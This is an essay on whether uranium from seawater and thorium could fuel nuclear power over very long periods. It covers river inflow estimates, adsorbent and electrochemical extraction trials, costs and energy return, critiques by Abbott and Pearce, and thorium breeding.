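Cohen's estimate of the inflow is probably too high. Dunk and colleagues compiled measurements from 80 rivers, which carry about 60% of the world's surface runoff, and weighted each river by its flow. They found an average of 0.29 parts per billion, less than a third of the concentration Cohen used. Their estimate of the water flow is close to his, so nearly all the difference comes from the concentration. At that concentration, rivers supply about 10,000 tonnes of uranium a year, give or take roughly 3,500, and the residence time rises to between 320,000 and 560,000 years. Degueldre (2017), in *Uranium as a renewable for nuclear energy*, also arrives at 10,000 tonnes, from an earlier survey of rivers, and considers it more realistic than Cohen's value. In that survey, leaving out just the Ganges–Brahmaputra and the Yellow River lowers the average concentration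 by 40%.

Complete fission of 10,000 tonnes of uranium a year would yield about 26 TW, or 17 to 35 TW given the uncertainty in the river measurements. Nobody could withdraw the whole inflow indefinitely, because the concentration in Cohen's equation would fall to zero. Withdrawing half of it would yield 13 TW, which is less than the world uses now. Withdrawing Cohen's 6,500 tonnes a year would eventually reduce the concentration to 35% of its present level, so the cost would nearly triple instead of rising by a quarter.

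Uranium may also enter the sea through groundwater that seeps in without passing through a river. Dunk and colleagues estimate that this brings 150 to 4,300 tonnes a year. Degueldre estimates 10,000 tonnes, as much as the rivers bring, but calls the figure imprecise.

More recent work on the seabed also allows for a larger inflow. Hong, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Overlooked shelf sediment reductive sinks of dissolved rhenium and uranium*, measured how fast the mud of the East China Sea takes up uranium. They estimate that shallow seabeds around the world remove some 13,600 tonnes a year, a loss that earlier budgets had treated as negligible. This brings total losses to about 24,000 tonnes a year, nearly twice the known inputs. The sea may be losing uranium now and regaining it during ice ages, when sea level falls and exposes much of the shallow seabed, or geochemists may have missed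 a large source. If a missing source accounted for the whole gap, the inflow would be equivalent to about 60 TW and the residence time would be about 190,000 years, close to Cohen's figure.

For now, the best-supported estimate is that rivers carry 10,000 tonnes of uranium into the sea each year. *Uranium Isotope Evidence for Persistent Global Ocean Anoxia Across the Ediacaran–Cambrian Transition* uses a residence time of 400,000 to 500,000 years, which is consistent with that inflow.

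None of these studies supports the stronger claim by the Canadian Nuclear Association, an industry body, that whenever people extract uranium from seawater, the same amount leaches out of rocks to replace it. Most of the inflow comes from the weathering of rocks on land, which doesn't speed up when the concentration of uranium in the sea falls. Degueldre estimates that direct leaching from the seabed adds between 10 and 100 tonnes a year. A lower concentration does slow the loss of uranium to sediment, but this would take hundreds of thousands of years to offset a steady withdrawal.

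Degueldre, Dawson and Najdanovic-Visak (2019), in *Nuclear fuel cycle, with a liquid ore and fuel*, count any withdrawal smaller than the river inflow as renewable but recommend only 1,000 tonnes a year, which would hardly change the concentration of uranium in seawater. They assume a fast reactor needs 7 tonnes per gigawatt-year of electricity, so 1,000 tonnes a year would supply about 150 large reactors. If all of that uranium fissioned, it would supply 2.6 TW, about a seventh of present energy use.

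### Would it last five billion years?

Cohen's 1983 calculation leaves out radioactive decay. Uranium-238 has a half-life of about 4.5 billion years, so more than half of today's uranium will decay within 5 billion years even if nobody mines it. Decay destroys about 10,000 tonnes of the crust's uranium a year, roughly as much as rivers carry to the sea.

If *U₀* is the amount in the crust now and δ the fraction that decays each year, the amount left after *t* years of withdrawals is

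U = U₀e^(−δt) − (R/δ)(1 − e^(−δt)).

If 6,500 tonnes were extracted each year, about 11% of the crust's uranium would remain after 5 billion years, not the half that Cohen set aside. Before then, rivers would stop replacing all the uranium extracted. If the uranium they carry declines in proportion to the amount in the crust, an inflow that starts at 10,000 tonnes a year will fall below 6,500 after about 1.5 billion years. Even Cohen's inflow of 32,000 tonnes would do so after 4.3 billion.

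Touran's headline figure of more than 4 billion years has the same gap. He divides the energy in half the crust's uranium, plus that in the much smaller amounts in the sea and known ores, by the world's yearly energy use. Allowing for decay reduces his result to about 3.3 billion years.

Uranium-235 would decay much faster, since its half-life is 704 million years, according to Do the Math. After 5 billion years, less than 1% of it would remain. Enrichment plants could then no longer supply the fissile material to start a breeder, so each new reactor would need plutonium from an older one.

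Cohen also relied on erosion to keep delivering uranium from fresh rock. An inflow of 32,000 tonnes a year adds up to 1.6 × 10¹⁴ tonnes over 5 billion years, two and a half times the amount he thought the crust contains. Rivers could deliver that much only if the same uranium reached the sea more than once, as mountain-building lifts old seabed above the water and it erodes again. Cohen had this cycle in mind, but fission destroys uranium, so whatever people use can't be recycled this way. The modern figure for the inflow adds up to 5 × 10¹³ tonnes over the same period, about three-quarters of the crust's uranium, so it depends less on recycling.

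The Earth will probably stay habitable for far less than 5 billion years, because the Sun is slowly growing brighter. *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere* (2026) describes how the weathering of rocks responds. In a warmer climate, rain breaks rocks down faster, which removes carbon dioxide from the air. This limits the warming for a while, but plants need carbon dioxide, so they eventually die from either a lack of it or the heat.

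Most studies estimate that life on land will last about another billion years, according to *Seafloor Weathering and Stochastic Outgassing Unlikely to Significantly Shorten the Future Lifespan* (2025), which finds that it will probably last at least that long unless the release of volcanic gases fluctuates strongly. In the model used in *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere* (2024), plants weather rocks less as they grow less, so carbon dioxide lasts longer, and complex life on land may survive nearly twice as long as earlier work suggested.

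In a later letter, *Long-Term Energy Solutions*, Cohen (2004) uses the shorter horizon. He claims that breeders could supply the world's energy for the billion years he expected life on Earth to last, without appreciably lowering the sea's uranium concentration. The modern river figures support the claim about supply better than the claim about concentration. If people withdrew 6,500 tonnes a year for a billion years, 76% of the crust's uranium would remain, and rivers would still bring slightly more than people took. But the sea's uranium concentration would fall to about 11% of its present level, and by Cohen's rule uranium would cost nine times as much to collect.

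Breeders would still be economical after that increase if his starting price is right. He put the cost of seawater uranium at $250 a pound in 2004. Nine times that is $2,250, which by his 1983 conversion would add about 0.07 cents per kilowatt-hour. So the sea could plausibly supply enough fuel for roughly 17 TW for a billion years, though not for 5 billion.

### Drawing the stock down

A civilisation that wanted more power could extract uranium from the sea faster than rivers supply it. MacKay (2009), in *Nuclear?*, based his estimate of the extraction rate on ocean circulation. Half of the world's seawater is in the Pacific, where deep water returns to the surface only about every 1,600 years. If people extracted 10% of the sea's uranium over that time, they would get 280,000 tonnes a year.

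In once-through reactors this would support 1,750 gigawatts of electricity, more than four times the world's nuclear capacity when he wrote. Breeders, which he assumed would get 60 times as much energy from the uranium, would support about 105 terawatts (TW) of electricity, or roughly 300 TW of thermal power. Complete fission of the same uranium would release about 720 TW. MacKay also considered using breeders with a tenth of the river inflow, which he, like Cohen, put at 32,000 tonnes a year. That would give each of six billion people 5 kilowatt-hours of electricity a day, compared with 420 from the sea's existing stock.

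The gap is so wide because the sea has accumulated uranium for a very long time. It holds about 450,000 years of river inflow at the modern rate. People who live on the inflow can use that much uranium only once every 450,000 years, whereas at MacKay's rate they would use it in about 16,000 years and have 28 times as much power in the meantime. In general, drawing the stock down over *T* years yields more power than the whole inflow by a factor of

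residence time ÷ T.

The table applies Cohen's equation to several withdrawals, using both his estimate of the inflow and the modern one. It assumes complete fission, and that people could keep collecting uranium however dilute it became in the sea.

| Uranium withdrawn each year | Thermal power | Outcome if rivers bring 32,000 tonnes a year | Outcome if rivers bring 10,000 tonnes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
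| 1,000 tonnes | 2.6 TW | Settles at 97% of present level | Settles at 90% |
| 6,500 tonnes | 17 TW | Settles at 80% | Settles at 35% |
| 7,400 tonnes | 19 TW, present use | Settles at 77% | Settles at 26% |
| 16,000 tonnes | 41 TW | Settles at 50% | Runs out in 440,000 years |
| 40,000 tonnes | About 100 TW | Runs out in 230,000 years | Runs out in 130,000 years |
| 280,000 tonnes | 720 TW | Runs out in 17,000 years | Runs out in 16,000 years |

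The dispute over river inflow matters a great deal for plans spanning millions of years, but it makes almost no difference at MacKay's rate. Even at 100 TW and with the lower inflow, the sea's uranium concentration would take about 60,000 years to fall by half, so for most purposes the inflow isn't a practical limit on power.

Drawing down the sea's uranium leaves less for later generations. If people removed all of it and then stopped collecting, the sea would take about 450,000 years to regain roughly two-thirds of what it holds now. Until then, people who needed uranium from water would have to rely mainly on rivers, where it is less than a tenth as concentrated as in the sea today.

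The mixing of the ocean sets a much higher ceiling. Collectors near the surface can take only the uranium that currents bring them. If the whole ocean flowed past them once every 1,600 years and they caught all its uranium, they would get 2.8 million tonnes a year, enough to supply about 7,200 TW. MacKay assumed that people might manage to catch 10% of this, but when he wrote, nobody had extracted uranium from seawater on an industrial scale. Even supplying today's 19 TW with a 10% catch would mean treating about 2.2 × 10¹³ tonnes of seawater a year, roughly two-thirds of the flow of all the world's rivers.

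## Could seawater uranium be collected at the needed scale and cost?

A tonne of seawater contains 3.3 milligrams of uranium and about 35 kilograms of salt. Most researchers try to extract the uranium with an *adsorbent*, a material that holds dissolved uranium on its surface. They leave the adsorbent in the sea for several weeks while currents carry water past it, then bring it ashore and wash the uranium off.

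### How a fibre collects uranium

Uranium in seawater exists as uranyl, a uranium atom joined to two oxygen atoms. Three carbonate ions surround each uranyl ion, so an adsorbent has to bind uranyl more strongly than carbonate does. The usual choice is amidoxime, a chemical group containing nitrogen and oxygen. Schneider and Gill (2014) explain in *Characterization and Deployment Studies and Cost Analysis of Seawater Uranium* that two neighbouring amidoxime groups bind the same uranyl ion. To make adsorbent fibre, a manufacturer bombards polyethylene with electrons, which creates reactive sites. Acrylonitrile attaches to those sites, and hydroxylamine then turns it into amidoxime.

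A fibre collects uranium quickly at first and more slowly as its binding sites fill. Schneider and Gill describe this with the equation

uptake = maximum × *t*/(*t* + half-time),

where *t* is the time in the water. For one fibre from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, the maximum was 4.89 grams of uranium per kilogram of fibre and the half-time was 28 days. It would hold 2.4 grams after four weeks and 3.3 after 60 days, but another 60 days would add only 0.6. The binding reaction absorbs heat, so a fibre holds more uranium in warm water than in cold.

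Amidoxime also binds other metals. Seawater contains about four million magnesium ions for every uranium atom, and Gill (2016) found that magnesium and calcium make up most of the metal on an adsorbent that still has plenty of free binding sites. Vanadium causes more trouble, although seawater contains only two or three vanadium atoms per uranium atom. It binds so firmly that acid strong enough to remove it damages the amidoxime. Chemists are looking for more selective materials. The American Nuclear Society's *New, efficient way to extract uranium from seawater reported* (2025) describes a porous crystalline material that takes up uranium and leaves vanadium in the water. However, the material's developers filter seawater through it, which requires a way to move the water.

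Natural organic matter can also hinder collection by coating the fibres, as can algae and shells that build up on them, according to *Extraction of uranium from seawater* by Guidez and Gabriel (2016), of the French atomic energy commission. Hanging the fibres deeper, where there is less light, should reduce algae growth, but deeper water is also colder.

Once the fibres are ashore, an acid wash releases the uranium, and a plant purifies it into yellowcake, the uranium oxide powder that mines also produce. The fibres can then go back into the sea. Schneider and Gill assume they can be used six times, losing 5% of their capacity each time. A kilogram of fibre that collects 3.33 grams of uranium on its first use would collect about 17.6 grams in total before it needed replacing.

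### Using an electric current

Electrochemical collectors pass a current through seawater between two electrodes. Uranyl gains electrons at the negative electrode and forms a solid oxide that sticks to it. In work described by Physics World, researchers applied short pulses of current to a carbon electrode coated with amidoxime. Each pulse attracts sodium and calcium as well as uranyl, but the sodium and calcium can drift away between pulses while the solid uranium oxide stays. The oxide can keep building up, so the number of binding sites doesn't limit how much uranium the electrode can hold, as it does with a fibre.

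In 2025, Yanjing Wang and colleagues reported in *Nature Sustainability* on a cell that collects uranium from seawater at both electrodes and runs on only 0.6 volts. They estimate that it would produce uranium for about $83 per kilogram. The engineering website Hackaday compares this with a market price of "$70–85", which is the price per pound of yellowcake, the unit traders use. That is about $180–220 per kilogram of uranium, so the cell's uranium would cost less than half the market price.

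The experiments do not yet support such a low cost. The main tests used salt water with 1–50 parts per million of uranium. The cell recovered nearly all of the uranium at 20 parts per million, but that concentration is 6,000 times higher than in the sea. When run for ten hours on real seawater, the cell recovered 100% of the uranium from one sample and 85.3% from another. These runs show that the chemistry can work at natural concentrations, but not how long the electrodes last or what it costs to bring them enough water.

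A kilogram of uranium is spread through 300,000 tonnes of seawater, so producing it for $83 would require the whole operation to cost less than 0.03 cents per tonne of water. Guidez and Gabriel calculate that lifting a tonne of water 10 metres takes about 0.03 kilowatt-hours, which would cost about 0.15 cents at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. The $83 estimate is therefore plausible only if currents, or pumps already running for another purpose, move the water. Later experiments are still small. *High-efficiency electrochemical uranium extraction from seawater enabled by Fe-involved coordination modification strategy* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports recovering 60 micrograms of uranium from 20 litres of natural seawater. This was about 90% of the uranium in the water, but far too little to test durability at an industrial scale.

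### What the tests have collected

The best-documented trial at sea took place off Japan between 1999 and 2001. Seko and colleagues (2003), in *Aquaculture of Uranium in Seawater by a Fabric-Adsorbent Submerged System*, hung three cages 20 metres below the surface, 7 kilometres from the coast. The cages held 52,000 sheets of adsorbent fabric weighing 350 kilograms in total. The fabric spent 240 days in the water, with several breaks for retrieval and washing, and collected more than a kilogram of yellowcake, or about 3 grams per kilogram of fabric. Guidez and Gabriel note that all the immersions fell between June and October, so the trial did not show how the fabric would perform in winter. The trial also did not show what a kilogram would cost in regular production, because the team needed a platform, boats and a treatment plant to collect about as much uranium as a small mine produces in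 minutes.

American researchers later developed better fibres. An Oak Ridge material collected 5.2 grams of uranium per kilogram in 49 days in natural seawater, about eight times the average daily rate of the Japanese fabric. But the tests took place in a laboratory, according to Mining.com's *Scientists extract uranium from seawater*, so the fibres did not have to survive storms or be moored and hauled in.

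China has tested adsorbents at sea. The state nuclear company CNNC opened a floating test platform in the South China Sea in 2023, according to World Nuclear News' *CNNC launches test platform to extract uranium from seawater*. In February 2026, Chinese institutions announced that they had extracted a kilogram of uranium under real marine conditions. TechRadar's *China has extracted 1000g of uranium from just seawater* reports that the institutions published no figures for efficiency, energy return or cost. Japan had collected nearly as much about 25 years earlier, so it is hard to tell how much the new materials improve on the old ones. A kilogram would run a one-gigawatt once-through reactor for about three minutes. From 2026 to 2030, China plans to improve the technology and build up know-how, according to Beijing Review's *China seeks to expand extraction of strategic minerals from seawater*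 (2026), which mentions no production target.

In July 2026, the Texas start-up SuperCritical Materials announced a licence from the US Department of Energy for a way of making adsorbent from acrylic fibre. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a government laboratory in Washington State, had led the research. In PNNL's 2018 account, researchers tested the fibre in seawater pumped from a nearby bay and produced five grams of yellowcake. A chemist on the project said that even waste yarn would do as raw material. The company wants to work at industrial scale, and its artwork shows a ship with fibres in flooded chambers below deck. But *SuperCritical Materials licenses technology for uranium seawater extraction* (Nuclear News, 2026) reports that it has not announced a timetable, its production capacity or how it will deploy the fibres. The licence allows the company to try the method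 but is not evidence that the fibre works in bulk.

### Supplying 100 terawatts

If fission supplied 100 TW of heat, about five times the world's present energy use, breeders would need about 40,000 tonnes of uranium a year, and once-through reactors about 6.5 million. (MacKay assumes slightly more efficient once-through reactors, which would need 5.4 million.) In the table, collectors are assumed to catch 10% of the uranium in the water that passes them, and each kilogram of fibre is assumed to collect 17.6 grams in a year of six 60-day uses.

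| For 100 TW of heat | Breeders | Once-through reactors |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium per year | 40,000 tonnes | 6.5 million tonnes |
| Seawater passing the collectors per year | 1.2 × 10¹⁴ tonnes | 2 × 10¹⁶ tonnes |
| Compared with the flow of all rivers | 4 times | 600 times |
| Compared with the Kuroshio current | 8% | 12 times |
| New fibre per year | 2.3 million tonnes | 370 million tonnes |

Guidez and Gabriel estimate that the Kuroshio, a warm current that flows past Japan, carries 5.2 million tonnes of uranium a year. Breeders could get enough from a small part of that flow. But 100 TW of once-through reactors would need more than the whole current carries, and more than twice the 2.8 million tonnes a year that ocean circulation can bring to the surface. The sea therefore cannot fuel them for long, however good adsorbents become.

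The fibre requirements differ just as much. The world makes roughly 400 million tonnes of plastic a year, so supplying breeders would take less than 1% of that, while once-through reactors would take nearly all of it. These figures use laboratory performance. At the rate that the Japanese fabric achieved at sea, breeders would need nearly 9 million tonnes of adsorbent in the water at once. MacKay scaled up the same trial for a single one-gigawatt once-through reactor and found that it would take 100,000 copies of the experiment. That comes to 35,000 tonnes of fabric. (He prints 350,000 tonnes, but his figure of 35 kilograms for each of the million people sharing the reactor gives the lower number.)

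Schneider and Gill's cost analysis uses a layout from Japan's atomic energy agency. Braids of fibre 60 metres long stand 8 metres apart on chains laid along the seabed, in water 100–200 metres deep. A field 68 kilometres long and 10 wide would hold about 1.2 million braids and produce 1,200 tonnes of uranium a year. Breeders supplying 100 TW would need 33 such fields, covering 22,000 square kilometres, a little more than the area of Wales. Once-through reactors supplying the same power would need fields with a total area larger than India's.

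Guidez and Gabriel ask whether the first braids in a field would use up the uranium before the water reached the rest. A current of only 10 centimetres a second across the field's long side would carry more than 40,000 tonnes of uranium a year through the braids. The field would remove about 3% of it, so depletion looks manageable as long as the water keeps moving. Finding enough warm, shallow sites and keeping the equipment working may be harder. *Uranium from seawater* (2017), a review of the braid system, raises doubts about whether the system is practical at the scale the nuclear industry would need, and discusses how it would fit with laws that protect the marine environment.

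Pumping seawater would avoid such huge fields. Guidez and Gabriel reject it because the uranium in a cubic metre of seawater would yield only 0.17 kilowatt-hours of electricity in a once-through reactor, while a desalination plant uses about 2.5 kilowatt-hours to process the same amount of water. That rules out pumping for once-through reactors unless the process needs far less pressure than desalination. But breeders would get 60 to 167 times as much energy from the uranium, or 10–28 kilowatt-hours per cubic metre, and could easily supply the energy that pumping needs.

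Coastal power stations already pump large amounts of seawater for cooling. *Limitations of Nuclear Power as a Sustainable Energy Source* (Pearce, 2012) gives a flow of 476,500 gallons a minute, or about 950 million cubic metres a year, for a one-gigawatt reactor, which would warm the water by a realistic 16 °C. Guidez and Gabriel's figure of 40 million cubic metres a year, containing 130 kilograms of uranium, is much too low, because the reactor's waste heat would warm that much water by nearly 400 °C. At Pearce's flow, the water passing through in a year contains about 3 tonnes of uranium. A once-through reactor needs more than 160 tonnes a year, so its cooling water could supply only 2% of its fuel. A breeder of the same size fissions only about a tonne a year, so it could in principle run on a third of the uranium in its cooling water. Engineers would still have to extract that third from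 fast-moving water without slowing the flow too much.

### What it would cost

Schneider and Gill estimate that the Oak Ridge fibre would produce uranium for $606 per kilogram, with a 95% range of $420 to $1,000. Of this, $348 is for making the fibre, $223 for mooring and hauling it, and $35 for washing and purification. The cost therefore depends mainly on how much uranium each kilogram of fibre collects over its life. If the fibre held 4 grams of uranium per kilogram after 60 days and kept its full capacity through many uses, the cost would fall to about $350.

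In an earlier analysis of the Japanese braids, *The Cost of Recovering Uranium from Seawater*, Schneider and Sachde (2013) used vendors' prices and ordinary engineering methods. Guidez and Gabriel quote $1,000–1,400 per kilogram for estimates from that period and consider them little more than rough guesses, because nobody has designed the anchoring for such a field or priced its repairs. Lindner and Schneider (2015), in *Review of cost estimates for uranium recovery from seawater*, put recent estimates at $400–1,000 per kilogram, several times the market price at the time. They add that five decades of cost studies had not shown convincingly that seawater could compete with mines. Schneider took part in all three analyses, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent studies would be.

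Uranium at these prices would add much more to the cost of electricity from a once-through reactor than from a breeder. A once-through reactor produces about 47,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity from a kilogram of natural uranium, by Schneider and Gill's figures. A breeder that fissioned all of it at 37% efficiency would produce 8.3 million kilowatt-hours.

| Price of uranium per kilogram | Added cost per kilowatt-hour, once-through | Added cost per kilowatt-hour, breeder |
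|---|---|---|
| $100 | 0.2 cents | 0.001 cents |
| $300 | 0.6 cents | 0.004 cents |
| $1,000 | 2.1 cents | 0.012 cents |

Even if a breeder fissioned only 36% of its uranium, as MacKay's factor implies, fuel at $1,000 per kilogram would add just 0.03 cents.

For once-through reactors, the price matters much more. On Cochran and colleagues' figures, a breeder's savings on uranium start to cover its extra construction cost when uranium reaches $560 per kilogram, slightly less than the $606 that seawater uranium would cost. Guidez and Gabriel, by contrast, expect breeders to become profitable well before mined uranium gets as expensive as seawater uranium. If better adsorbents make seawater uranium cheaper, electricity companies will have even less reason to build breeders, which could delay the reactors that a much larger energy supply would need.

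### Energy spent and energy returned

Schneider and Gill calculate that a once-through reactor would return 16 times the energy spent on collecting its uranium from the sea, about a tenth of the ratio for mined uranium. They count the energy in the plastic, chemicals, chains, boats and treatment plant.

Guidez and Gabriel made a much rougher estimate. They assume that a kilogram of uranium requires about 500 kilograms of adsorbent. Borrowing a figure from fishing fleets, they allow 2.5 megawatt-hours to bring the adsorbent ashore, and they allow another 10 to manufacture it. The uranium would yield about 52.5 megawatt-hours of electricity, so the return is only about 4 to 1, before counting anything else. They also cite a detailed study by the technology's proponents that puts the ratio at 12. (They say the ratio for mined uranium is "more than 300 times higher", which conflicts with Schneider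 and Gill's factor of ten. They may have meant that the ratio itself is above 300.)

Collecting uranium for once-through reactors would use between 6% and 24% of their output. Breeders would raise the energy return at least 60-fold, to 250 to 1 or more even on the pessimistic figures, so the energy needed for collection would hardly matter.

### Abbott's case against 15 terawatts

A civilisation with enough uranium would still have to build and run the reactors. Derek Abbott, an electrical engineer at the University of Adelaide, argued in 2011 that nuclear power could never supply the 15 TW the world then used (summarised in Zyga, 2011, *Why nuclear power will never supply the world's energy needs*). He thinks even 1 TW would stretch resources and that money would be better spent on solar thermal power.

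Abbott accepts that the sea's uranium could in theory fuel conventional reactors for 5,700 years at that rate, but expects the falling concentration to make extraction uneconomic in much less than 30. Yet his own figures imply that reactors would use about 800,000 tonnes a year, which would remove only 0.5% of the sea's uranium in 30 years. Even if the top 200 metres never mixed with deeper water, the uranium concentration there would fall by only about 10%. The rate of mixing is a better reason for doubt, because reactors would use nearly 30% of the uranium that circulation brings to the surface each year. Breeder reactors would need only about 6,000 tonnes a year. Abbott dismisses them as too complex and expensive to compete, which fairly describes their record so far.

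Abbott's total of 15,000 reactors, at about a gigawatt each, assumes that all 15 TW has to be electricity. The 5,700-year figure is consistent with 15 TW of heat, which about 5,000 reactors could supply. *Nuclear Power Highly Impractical for Future* (2014), a blog post that otherwise agrees with Abbott, also objects that 15,000 gigawatts was three times the world's generating capacity in 2010. This correction matters for replacing today's fuels, but it doesn't help with long-run growth, because 100 TW of heat would take more than 33,000 reactors.

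If each reactor lasts 50 years, a fleet of 15,000 needs 300 replacements a year, almost one a day. Abbott considers this unrealistic because a reactor takes 6–12 years to build, but companies can build many at once. This rate would mean having 1,800 to 3,600 under construction at any time. At the industry's peak in the mid-1980s, a little over 30 new reactors started supplying power each year. Abbott's fleet would need nine times that rate and a 100 TW fleet about twenty times, though a much larger economy would be building them.

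Abbott allows 20.5 square kilometres for each reactor, including its exclusion zone and fuel plants. At that size, 15,000 reactors would take up about 0.2% of the world's land. Finding suitable sites is harder than finding enough land, because sites need cooling water and should be far from cities and from areas prone to earthquakes or floods. Readers debated this on *Is Nuclear Energy the Answer?* (2019), a discussion page on the climate website Skeptical Science. One objected that most of the 20.5 square kilometres is a buffer around a single reactor and that several reactors can share a site. Another replied that very few sites have as many as six. Cooling towers would allow reactors to be built inland, but they also need water, and air cooling makes a power station less efficient.

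Accidents are a harder objection to answer. Abbott counts 11 full or partial core melts in 14,000 reactor-years. At that rate, 15,000 reactors would have about one a month. Newer designs should do better, but Petroski and Wood's target is one significant release of radioactivity per million reactor-years, nearly 800 times lower than the past rate of core melts. The real gap is smaller, because not every core melt releases much radioactivity. Pearce cites a review of past accidents that casts doubt on whether new designs are any less risky.

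In a later article, Abbott (2012) makes his most original argument, that scarce metals in the reactor vessel and core would limit nuclear power more strictly than uranium, though not in the near future. He names hafnium, which absorbs neutrons; beryllium, which reflects them; zirconium, which encloses the fuel; and niobium, which strengthens the steel. On Skeptical Science, one reader claimed that civilian reactors don't use hafnium, and another replied that the manufacturer Westinghouse puts it in control rods.

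Whichever of them is right, designers have alternatives. Boron also absorbs neutrons, most power reactors work without a beryllium reflector, and fast breeders enclose their fuel in steel. Zirconium is more common in the Earth's crust than copper. Estimates of when these metals will run out, like those for uranium, depend on known deposits and present prices. Abbott's stronger point is that neutrons damage whatever metal the builders choose. The metal eventually has to be replaced, and radioactive scrap is difficult to recycle.

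### Pearce and the energy cost of growing fast

In *Thermodynamic limitations to nuclear energy deployment as a greenhouse gas mitigation technology* (2008), Pearce, an engineer then at Michigan Technological University, objects to how quickly nuclear power would have to grow. He calculates that output would have to rise by 10.5% a year from 2010 to 2050 to replace fossil fuels and meet new demand. A fleet growing that fast has to spend much of its energy on building more reactors, which he calls energy cannibalism.

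If building a reactor uses as much energy as it produces in *T* years, and the fleet grows by a fraction *g* each year, then construction uses roughly *g* × *T* of the fleet's output. At Pearce's growth rate of 10.5% a year, construction would use all of the output if *T* were about 9.5 years. Schneider and Gill put the energy used by reactor construction and the rest of the fuel chain, apart from obtaining uranium, at about 3% of a plant's output. That is 1.5 years of output over a 50-year life, so construction would use at most 16% of the fleet's output at Pearce's rate and under 5% at 3% growth.

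Pearce's stricter limit is about greenhouse gases. Poorer ore takes more energy to mine and process, which causes more emissions as long as that energy comes from fossil fuels. He finds that a fleet growing by 10.5% a year might need ore with at least 0.1% uranium just to break even on emissions. Seawater is far below that concentration, but concentration matters only because it affects the energy needed to collect the uranium, and breeders would make that energy negligible for each kilowatt-hour. Emissions would also fall as reactors and other low-carbon sources supplied more of the energy for mining and construction. Pearce's 2012 analysis covers only technology already in use in the United States, so it does not account for breeders.

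His other objections concern cost, insurance, waste and public trust. He argues that governments subsidise nuclear power by capping operators' liability, since insurers won't cover the full cost of a major accident. He would call a reactor safe enough only if it physically couldn't melt down and people would accept it in the middle of New York. Higher prices could pay for insurance, but money can't guarantee public acceptance. Breeders would ease the waste problem by fissioning plutonium and similar elements, which stay dangerous longest. Each round of reprocessing would still fail to recover some of these elements, and the fission products would need safe storage for several centuries.

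Pearce's growth argument is weak for a fleet of breeder reactors, because the fuel they breed would let the fleet grow by only about 6% a year. At that rate, construction would use less than a tenth of the fleet's output, and the supply of plutonium would limit growth before the energy needed for construction did.

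## How much energy could thorium and uranium in ordinary rock supply?

Thorium is more than three times as common as uranium in the Earth's crust, but the sea contains almost none. The World Nuclear Association's *Thorium* explains that thorium is plentiful in sands but not in seawater because its oxide hardly dissolves. The little thorium that rivers carry sticks to grains of mud and sinks. People therefore have to mine thorium rather than collect it from seawater with adsorbents.

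### Known deposits and cheap by-products

Most thorium supplies come from monazite, a heavy phosphate mineral that also contains rare earth metals. Waves and currents have concentrated it in beach sands, especially in India. The 2016 edition of the official uranium survey put the world's thorium resources at about 6.36 million tonnes, including 846,000 tonnes in India. The World Nuclear Association warns that this figure is less reliable than the one for uranium. Countries have no shared standard for counting thorium, some estimate it by multiplying their monazite resources by an assumed thorium content, and hardly anyone explores for it.

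Complete fission of 6.36 million tonnes would release 5 × 10²³ joules, about five times the energy in recoverable fossil fuels. At the world's current rate of energy use, 19 TW, this would last about 850 years.

Much of this thorium would be cheap as long as miners were already digging for something else. Jordan, Eggert and colleagues (2014), in *Thorium*, estimated the cost of producing pure thorium oxide from different kinds of deposit. Mines that dig up sand for its titanium could also separate the monazite and sell its rare earths, leaving thorium as a by-product at $8–19 per kilogram. If the price of thorium also had to cover processing the monazite, it would be $65–156, and if it had to cover the whole mine, more than $760. At Bear Lodge, a rare earth deposit in Wyoming, thorium would cost $92 per kilogram as a by-product and $345 on its own.

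Jordan and colleagues then considered 373 gigawatts of thorium-fuelled generating capacity, close to the size of today's nuclear industry. Over 500 years it would need 1.8 million tonnes of thorium oxide, which known deposits could provide even if miners recovered only 56% of their thorium. They expect supply to be more of a problem in the medium term, because it would depend on the markets for titanium and rare earths. Rare earth companies regard thorium as a radioactive nuisance, and some advertise how little of it their deposits contain.

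The mines and projects in the study could together yield about 5,400 tonnes of thorium oxide a year as a by-product, although only the Indian one had the equipment to recover it. The hypothetical reactors would use 10 tonnes per gigawatt-year, so this would support about 540 gigawatts of electricity. Breeders that fissioned all of the thorium would produce 12 TW of heat. Supplying 100 TW would take eight times as much thorium, which would probably require mines that produce thorium as their main product.

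### How thorium becomes fuel

When thorium-232 absorbs a neutron it becomes thorium-233, which decays within about half an hour to protactinium-233. Half of the protactinium then decays to fissile uranium-233 in 27 days. Thorium can't start this process alone, so a reactor needs uranium-235, plutonium or existing uranium-233 to provide the first neutrons.

By Weinberg's figures, uranium-233 releases about 2.25 neutrons for each slow neutron it absorbs, compared with about 2.1 for plutonium-239. One neutron has to continue the chain reaction, and the liquid-fuelled reactor Weinberg was considering would lose another 0.16. That leaves 1.09 to make new fuel, a surplus of 9%. British physicists had just measured only 2.18 neutrons, which would have cut the surplus to 2%, and Weinberg's laboratory at Oak Ridge hurried to repeat the measurement. Its results supported the higher value, and the accepted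 figure today is close to 2.3. Even so, a surplus of around a tenth is small compared with that of plutonium in a fast reactor. Weinberg's figure for plutonium there is 2.9, which would leave a surplus of 74% after the same losses, and 30% if the losses were nearly four times as large.

Protactinium narrows the margin further, because if a protactinium nucleus absorbs a neutron before it decays, the reactor loses both the neutron and a nucleus that would have become fuel.

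Thorium breeders produce more power than fast reactors from each kilogram of fissile material. Weinberg therefore expected that, in theory, their number could grow about as fast even though they breed a smaller surplus of that material. He calculated that thorium breeders supplying 10 TW of electricity would need 7 million tonnes of thorium to start, a little more than today's listed resources. For the same output, fast breeders like the one then under construction in the United States would have needed about 30 million tonnes of uranium and thorium.

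There is little reason to use thorium in a fast reactor. According to the World Nuclear Association, fast neutrons split thorium directly only a tenth as readily as they split uranium-238, and enrichment plants have already left huge amounts of uranium-238 unused.

### Liquid fuel

Fission products build up in solid fuel and absorb neutrons that a thorium breeder needs to make new fuel. If the fuel is a liquid, a chemical plant can remove them while the reactor runs. Weinberg's team at first dissolved uranium sulphate in heavy water, which absorbs few neutrons. The team's second test reactor reached 6 megawatts of heat, but local overheating made a hole in the zirconium tank that separated the fuel from the surrounding blanket. The hot solution was also very corrosive.

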